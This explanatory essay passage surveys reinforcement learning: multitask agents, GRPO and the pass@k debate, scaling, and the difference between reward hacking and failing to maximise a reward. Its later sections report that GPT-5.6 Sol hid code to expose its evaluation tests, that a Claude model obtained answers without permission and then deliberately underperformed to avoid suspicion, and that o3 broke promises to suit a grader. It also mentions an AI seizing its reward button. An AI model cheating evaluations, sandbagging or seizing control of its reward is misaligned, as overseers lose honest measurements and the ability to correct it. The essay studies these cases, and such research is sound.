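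Hansen and colleagues also give Newt 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, because they consider learning so many tasks from scratch increasingly infeasible. Newt outperformed PPO and other baselines, but its demonstrations came from 200 separate agents that had each been trained on one task.

Newt needs further training for new tasks. It adapts quickly to the 20 tasks that MMBench sets aside for testing this, by practising with their rewards. In their notes on the released agents, the developers write that they do not expect the agents to generalise reliably to unseen tasks as they are.

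A simpler agent has since done better on the same benchmark. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MR.Q, which learns to predict future states and rewards but uses these predictions only to improve its internal description of each situation, not to plan. With 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks, and it stayed ahead in selected runs of up to 50 million steps. It also did better than Newt on unseen tasks, both before and after a little training on them.

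The researchers conclude that good representations matter more than planning. Their results clearly show that planning was unnecessary for beating Newt, but they are weaker evidence that good representations matter. In four groups of tasks, the researchers also tested plain TD3, which has neither planning nor predictive training. It matched or beat Newt in all four, so predictive training was unnecessary there too. MR.Q did improve on TD3 in three of the four groups.

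Training an agent on new tasks can also damage its performance on old ones. In *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with an agent trained on 70 tasks and taught it ten more at once. In their method, the agent briefly explores each new task at random, and the method looks for the known tasks that best explain what happened. It also keeps the agent's best recordings of the old tasks and penalises changes in how the agent responds to them. Before any retraining, the method performed better on the new tasks than four others. The agent still needed samples of the new rewards to choose its starting point, and then more practice to learn the tasks.

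### New goals from familiar parts

A new goal is easier to handle if it combines parts that the agent already knows. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests this with goals written in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". In one set of environments, a robot moves among coloured zones. A typical goal is to reach blue or magenta, and then yellow, without entering green on the way.

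A reward based only on the current position can't express this goal, as with the robot that had to go around a block, so the agent has to keep track of which part of the goal remains. SpecRLBench tests agents on goals they did not see in training, and has 19 versions of its environments, with moving zones, robot arms and teams of robots.

Guo and colleagues compared five methods, which differ in how much of the goal the policy is given at once. One gives the policy only the current subgoal. This makes unfamiliar goals easy to handle, since each is a series of familiar steps, but the policy can complete one step in a way that makes the next harder. For example, a robot that has to reach a blue or magenta zone and then a yellow one may go to the nearest blue zone and end up far from yellow, when a slightly more distant magenta zone was next to it. Other methods give the policy the whole sequence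 of subgoals or a summary of everything that remains, so it has to handle a much larger variety of inputs. The researchers found that existing methods have difficulty as goals and environments become more complex.

Even the hardest of these formulas, like an instruction in words, gives the agent more information than a reward alone would. The formula specifies which zones matter and in what order, and the environment indicates at every step which zones the robot is in.

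## Which rewards can reinforcement learning raise in a language model?

A language model can pursue a goal stated in words without being trained on a reward for it, as GPT-6 Astra did in NetHack. But AI companies also train these models on rewards, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Researchers call a reward verifiable if a program can compute it. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code on tests.

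The set-up resembles the grid. The problem given to the model is the starting state, each token the model writes is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It arrives after the last token, which may come thousands of tokens after the step that decided the outcome.

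### Comparing answers to the same question

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how well the policy will do. A popular variant for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without one. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

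Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Within a clipping limit like PPO's, the update makes every token in the correct answers more likely, including tokens in unnecessary steps, and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

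If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model learns nothing from the reward in such a group, however much computation the answers took. The same happens when all eight are correct. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time gets at least one correct answer in 7.7 per cent of groups of eight.

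In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that it helped to leave these groups out of each update and to permanently drop any problem the model got right in at least 90 per cent of attempts.

### New abilities, or old ones made more likely?

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces now and then. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

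pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1 per cent, pass@1 is 1 per cent and pass@256 is 92 per cent. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise one measure and lower the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

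The average reward has nearly tripled, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real language models. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics (using models with 7 to 32 billion weights), programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

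With so many attempts, a model might guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a school-level set, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and code that passes every test is nearly impossible to guess.

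Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They checked this directly on only two problems, where they found that the trained model's answers were probable under the base model. By contrast, a model that learned to imitate long answers from a stronger model solved problems that its base model could not.

They also found that training left much of the possible reward unearned. They tried six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and on problems similar to the training set, every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, these algorithms fell far short of making them fully reliable.

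*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result after much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The model found solution strategies that its base model lacked. To keep training stable, they periodically reset the policy, penalised its drift and controlled its randomness.

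### Both patterns in the same model

Later experiments found both gains and losses in pass@1024. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the 14-billion-weight base model rarely solved, training raised that model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

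Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort the models' answers by strategy. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in k attempts just by changing how often it uses each existing strategy.

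Some of the narrowing may come from training too long on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that if a model gets one answer in eight right, its pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on a few solutions. The argument is slightly too strong, because a model that solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time will sometimes get one answer in eight right by chance, and its pass@256 can still improve.

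In their training run, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before.

The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would not have changed the model, because every answer would have had an advantage of zero. In this experiment a wrong answer scored −1, so training could presumably push the model away from its failed answers and towards ones it had not tried.

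Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods mostly amplify lines of reasoning established very early in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable effect at the start of reinforcement learning and a clear one by the end. These features could already have been present but almost unused, so the finding does not settle whether reinforcement learning creates new features or strengthens existing ones.

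### Giving hard problems more weight

The fall in pass@k depends partly on what the algorithm maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of log p instead. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 per cent on a problem counts as much as going from 50 to 100 per cent. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

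log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so raising log p means raising pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with less weight on each successive term. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, pass@1. The new method includes more terms as the number of attempts per problem increases.

The change to the algorithm is small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the new method divides by their mean. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages become +3 and −1. The methods differ most on very hard and very easy problems. This table shows the weight each gives to a small improvement in a problem's success rate:

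| Method | Problem solved 1% of the time | 50% of the time | 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, with very large groups | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| New method, 16 attempts | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| New method, unlimited attempts | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems that the model almost always solves and problems that it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the fall in pass@k when the training set contains many easy problems.

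They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. At large k, GRPO again fell behind, while the new method beat the base model in seven of the eight comparisons. Its pass@1 was about as good as GRPO's or better. When a checker could pick out the correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as the new method to do equally well.

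This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the method works only with pass-or-fail rewards, and a problem still contributes nothing to training if none of the answers in its group are correct.

### When no attempt succeeds

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities by improving smaller steps that the model can already do. This is plausible because improvements in each step multiply over a long solution. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem in 2.8 per cent of attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, the success rate rises to 60 per cent.

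But a model can master every step and still never combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught three small language models each operation separately, until they made almost no mistakes. Qu then used GRPO to train them on sequences of two to four operations, with a reward of 1 only if every intermediate string was correct.

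Before this training, none of the three models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them never improved. Qu also gave copies of the models some worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning began. These are the results for one of the two models that had failed, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Worked examples of mixed sequences | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
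| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average of 47.6 per cent without any worked examples. According to its training records, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those successes were enough for it to start learning.

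Qu concludes that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without knowing what the base model can already do. With 100 examples, training raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it did more than make already common answers more common. Training had no effect when there were no successes. The experiment used very small models and an artificial task, but the same mechanism stalls agents in games with sparse rewards.

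Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they let a model try every problem 256 times. They chose ten problems that it had barely solved and ten just beyond its reach, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20. They then applied reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to the model's current level. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions account for part of the gain, but the method used a few dozen of them, far fewer than full imitation of a stronger model would need.

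Yue and colleagues were therefore right about a common effect of standard training, but the effect doesn't always occur. Part of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a new answer, since a language model gives every possible text some probability and so no answer is strictly new to it. Whether training can raise an arbitrary reward depends on whether the model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and a larger model may well succeed occasionally where these never did.

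### What more computing power buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success grows with training. They fitted this curve to the average success rate, R, on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the amount of computation used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half of its eventual gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value in one of their comparisons, the model has made 80 per cent of its eventual gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid.

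The researchers combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They report that DeepSeek also spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of the computation used for pretraining.

The performance ceiling that a model approached depended on the training recipe. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, though learning was slower at first. Many other popular techniques changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation and had a much higher ceiling.

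A ceiling of 0.61 means that, with the same model and recipe, about 39 per cent of attempts would still fail however long training continued, even though the problems were much like those the model had practised on and the rewards were exact. Extra computation alone therefore did not come close to maximising even this reward.

Other researchers fit a straight line instead, in which each doubling of computing power raises the score by the same amount. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model in 2026. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains in it have to slow eventually. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 updates of two training runs, and found the two fits almost indistinguishable. When they continued to 350 updates, the run on mathematics alone stayed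 closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off. It may therefore be hard to tell from early results whether a run will level off.

The predictions also worked better for mathematics than for programming and planning. Success at the training reward is a poor guide to how other abilities will change. When the researchers trained two models on the same mathematics problems, many scores outside mathematics rose for one model and fell for the other.

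### Training on rewards from games

Games offer exact rewards for tasks that require many decisions instead of one answer. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds several hundred game tasks so that a language model sees each scene as a grid of text characters and replies with a named action. The total reward in a standard game lies between −1 and 1, and a game lasts at most 512 steps.

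They trained one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of these tasks together. After 100 updates, each based on 1,024 games, its average return on new versions of the same tasks had risen from 0.012 to 0.319. One model can therefore learn from many reward functions at once, although this one was still far from the maximum return.

Some of the improvement carried over to problems that were not games. On 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the model's accuracy rose from 56.0 to 63.5 per cent. Training the same model on 100 mathematics problems gave 62.3 per cent, and training it on 100 programming problems gave 59.0 per cent. The lead over mathematics training is small, and the researchers' margin of error accounts for the choice of puzzles but not for variation between training runs. Tests on competition mathematics and on fixing real software were inconclusive.

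Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. In an easy version of the game *Snake*, multiplying the rate by five raised the final return from 0.587 to 0.900 when the model played 32 games per update. Doubling this higher rate made the return collapse towards zero.

The choice of actions can matter even more. In the NetHack training by Cupiał and colleagues, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with ready-made skills as with single commands, and 8.6 times as large when the models could use both. Training used stretches of only 16 decisions, which cover much more of the game when each decision is a skill rather than a single command. The reward function was the same each time, so a reward that is hard to raise with one set of actions may be much easier to raise with another.

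### Rewards that remain hard

Checking formal proofs comes closest to an ideal reward. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, so a model can't earn the reward with an argument that merely looks convincing. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

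Reinforcement learning was not the only reason for that proof, because Claude had also learned from human text and Alpöge guided the approach until the late stages. An exact reward can be extremely sparse. A reward of 1 for proving the Riemann hypothesis would have stayed at 0 until somebody had a proof, so GRPO could not have learned from it. Any contribution from reinforcement learning must have come from practice on other problems. But one success was enough, because a checker can pick a single valid proof out of any number of failures. For work like this, pass@k matters more than pass@1, and training that narrows a model's range of solutions could do real harm.

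Most work has no such checker. No program can reliably tell whether an essay is insightful or a research question is worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A language model can act as the judge, but then the reward depends on another model's assessment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the less independent a reward is of the model being trained, the more the measured gains depend on the base model, the choice of tasks and exploitable weaknesses in the judge. It also notes that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

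Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that, besides having a reliable check, a task must be repeatable in bulk. Cheng and colleagues' 200 updates, for example, each used 512 problems with 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total. A computer can produce and check that many answers to mathematics problems, but nobody can start that many companies to see which ones succeed.

Byrnes's $1 billion account is a clear example of this problem. Apart from the year of checking for tricks, the reward is easy to verify, since a program can read the balance. But GRPO would need several attempts from the same starting situation, and each attempt would take years and change the market for the others.

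## When an agent fails at the task, is the maximising at fault or the reward?

An agent that fails at its task may have collected too little reward, which is evidence that the algorithm can't maximise that reward. Or it may have collected plenty by doing something the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is evidence that the reward is bad, and often that the algorithm maximises it quite well. A reward can be bad even if a program computes it exactly, because it may reward the wrong thing.

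One way to tell which is at fault is to have a competent person do the same task and score them with the agent's reward function. If the person earns much more, the agent has failed to maximise the reward. If the agent earns as much or more without doing the task, the reward is wrong.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example. In the game *CoastRunners*, boats race around a course, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

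The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so this comparison is less decisive than it looks. Someone playing only for points might have gone to the lagoon too. But OpenAI also found that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. A better learning algorithm would therefore not have taught the agent to race, and would probably have taught it to circle more efficiently.

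DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as badly chosen reward shaping that changed the best policy. Safe shaping gives each state a progress score Φ, and a boat that returns to its starting point after n steps gains a total of γⁿΦ − Φ from it. This total is zero without discounting and negative with discounting if Φ is positive, so in either case the boat gains nothing by circling. In *CoastRunners*, the boat was rewarded for hitting three more targets on every lap of the lagoon.

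OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, or adding a small amount of human feedback. It also suggested working out a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong too. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might give too little weight to avoiding it where the stakes are higher.

### Low scores and false successes

NetHack's score is a less clear case. An agent can keep raising it without leaving the first floor, so it is a poor substitute for winning. The small language model that Cupiał and colleagues trained with single commands raised its score ninefold but hardly got any deeper, which resembles the boat race. But the model also failed to maximise the score, since it reached only 335 and a competent player who goes deep into the dungeon scores far more.

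*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, an agent playing NetHack was supposed to reach the Oracle, but it sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures, so a nearby monster can look like the Oracle. If the success check relies on what the game displays, the agent earns the same reward as a player who walked to the Oracle. Comparing the agent with a person therefore requires a measure of whether it did the task that doesn't depend on the reward.

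| Case | Agent's reward compared with a competent person's | What is at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *CoastRunners*, OpenAI | 20% higher | The reward |
| NetHack's Oracle, seen in a hallucination | The same for each success | The reward |
| *Private Eye*, Peng and colleagues | 100 points against 69,571 | The maximising |
| NetHack with single commands, Cupiał and colleagues | Far lower | Both |

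A person's return is a convenient comparison, but beating it doesn't prove that an agent has found the highest possible return. Nobody can control a simulated robot's joints by hand, so a robot agent has to be compared with a better-trained agent. If an agent that runs upright earns more than the HalfCheetah agent that shuffled along on its back, the shuffling agent failed to maximise its reward, even though it looks like a reward hacker.

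Language models complicate the test further. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions during an evaluation to reveal the tests it would face. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model couldn't have scored higher.

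### Rewards that wait for proof

Byrnes thinks an agent that could maximise sparse rewards would avoid many of these problems. In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's critique of Silver and Sutton argued that reward functions often reward something other than what people want, and that this makes AI less capable as well as less safe. The commenter's examples included research papers that look good but are wrong, and code that earns a reward but doesn't work.

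Byrnes replied that the commenter was confusing reward hacking with an inability to maximise sparse rewards. People could withhold the AI's reward until they had confirmed that the paper was right or that the code worked. If they later regretted a reward, they could undo the resulting changes to the AI's weights. Waiting for proof makes rewards sparser, so this remedy works only if the AI can learn from sparse rewards.

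Waiting to see whether code works in use would make rewards more accurate but rarer and slower, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's attempts produce working code, and 5 per cent produce broken code that looks right. A quick check that accepts both will reward 6 per cent of attempts, and five out of six rewards will reinforce broken code. If rewards are instead given after a year of use, which exposes 99 per cent of the broken programs, about 95 per cent of them will go to working code. But only 1.05 per cent of attempts will then earn a reward, and each result will take a year.

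The commenter objected that human judges would be slow and expensive, which would destroy most of the value of automation. Relying on them would also stop an AI from going far beyond what experts can check, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes answered that in the $1 billion bank account example, nobody has to judge the AI's work until the money is there, and that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

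The bank account example supports Byrnes on faked results, because invented profits can't be withdrawn and a year of checks would expose many kinds of fraud. Checking would take little work compared with building the business, so the commenter's point about expense is weak here. The point about slowness is much stronger, because if the business takes five years to build and the checks take another year, the agent gets its first reward after six.

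No current algorithm could learn to run a company that way, so designers use quicker substitutes, such as tests for code or points for hitting targets, and agents learn to exploit them. In this sense, weak maximising causes some of today's reward hacking. This is the strongest part of Byrnes's argument. But the commenter is right that, for now, the difficulty of checking results limits what people can train an AI to do.

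Better maximising would not entirely remove the problem. An agent earns the same reward for fraud that stays hidden until the reward button is pressed as for making a fortune honestly, and a powerful maximiser would look for whatever the checks miss. It could also seize the button. Byrnes accepts this, and expects the arrangement to work only until the AI can take the button and defend it.

The two also disagreed about research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Byrnes thinks a reward button would fail there because the AI would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and wrong arguments often do. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that in many fields checking a solution is easier than finding it. By this point, the commenter had agreed that people can judge the results of most commercial projects, but the two still disagreed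 about work whose quality may never become obvious.

### When the agent has to estimate the reward

An agent that plans ahead has to predict the rewards of possible futures, even if a program can read its current reward directly, as with a bank balance. Millidge argued in 2023 that agents in complex worlds must learn to make these predictions from examples, because nobody could write a rule that scores every possible situation. Unlike the real world, chess and Go have rules that define both the possible positions and what counts as a win.

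Millidge's example is an agent that is supposed to fill the universe with paperclips. If its reward depends on what it observes, the agent does best by staring at paperclips, and it loses reward when it looks away to make more. If the reward depends instead on the agent's internal model of the world, the designer has to know in advance how that model will represent paperclips, and the representation may change as the agent learns. Millidge admits that this doesn't prove a fixed rule is impossible.

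A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a planner tends to find them because it searches for the plans with the highest predicted reward. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 worthless plans and one good plan worth 2, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so some worthless plan will look better than the good one nearly nine times out of ten.

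This can resemble reward hacking, but the agent collects little real reward, so its maximising is at fault when judged against a competent person's. If real rewards arrive often enough, they can correct the agent's prediction errors. Dreamer, for example, keeps training its reward predictor on data from the real environment. But an agent with the bank account might have to wait years to find out that a prediction was wrong.

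The opposite error can also stall learning. An agent that does badly at first may learn a reward model that predicts failure everywhere, and so avoid even good actions. Remedies include making the agent explore and penalising it for straying too far from an earlier policy.

Millidge concludes that the accuracy of an agent's reward model limits how well it can optimise, and that an agent pushed beyond this limit will behave incoherently. This fits a case Byrnes mentions, in which language models trained too hard against a learned model of human approval can end up printing the same word over and over. The boat, however, behaved competently because the game actually rewarded it for going in circles. An error in the reward itself can therefore produce skilled behaviour that an error in the agent's estimate of the reward might not.

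### Shaped by reward, or seeking it?

The boat circled because training had reinforced circling, and it didn't need any concept of reward to do so. Meinke (2026) uses this example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model can seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might avoid cheating on a programming test only because it thinks a grader would probably notice.

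*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) had already disputed the idea that training produces agents that care about reward. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious motive to press the button itself. Doing so might even train it to stop putting rubbish away.

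Turner argues that selecting agents for getting high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim for it, because training selects just as strongly for caring about anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that cares about tidiness will do as well in training as one that cares about reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

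Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, which might include pressing the button. Turner points out that these proofs assume far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. But this means that a robot that tidies up and ignores an easily reached button has failed to maximise its reward, even though its designer is happy with it.

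Turner did not rule out agents that care about reward, and later specified that the essay was about methods such as PPO that adjust a policy without using a learned model of the world. The essay also left open two questions that matter for language models. Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. And if the training tasks are varied enough, every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while a habit useful for one task would be strengthened only by that task.

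### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the reward is right, a model that seeks it behaves the same way as a model that just does the task, so you can't tell them apart by their scores. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

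The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented the new belief as fact. The documents described what graders and other people preferred but never how an AI responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Putting the belief in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that it is taking a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

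A model that learns what its grader prefers may also assume that users want the same thing. To rule this out, the researchers set the preferences against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a certain feature, f, while users preferred its opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy's code had the feature:

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when users prefer it)

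A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, they tested neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the other authorities as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

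Another experiment had more at stake. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so, depending on what it had learned about the grader:

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The later version's odds of breaking a promise were about 68 times as high when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task as when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, they were about twice as high. The main change in the later version came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its promise in most attempts. It had broken promises about as often before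 reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, so the documents had not taught it to break them.

The later version of the model changed its behaviour to suit a reward that it had only read about and never received. In this respect it resembles the zero-shot agents that take a new reward function as an input, although it only had to choose between two kinds of behaviour. A reward-seeking model may therefore be easier to direct towards a new reward, but whether it behaves well depends on what it believes the grader will reward.

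The honesty results come from two versions of one model on one kind of task, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests that training in reward hacking can increase reward-seeking, although the two are different.

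### Does varied training make reward-seeking more likely?

Researchers have since studied Turner's remark about varied tasks. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewards in a single environment. A habit that works only there can be strengthened 1,000 times. If the same number of rewards is spread evenly over 100 environments, each such habit can be strengthened only ten times. But reasoning about what the grader will reward may help in all of them, so it could still be strengthened 1,000 times.

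In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested the framework on real language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

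But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The o3 result also may not apply to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain this, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell.

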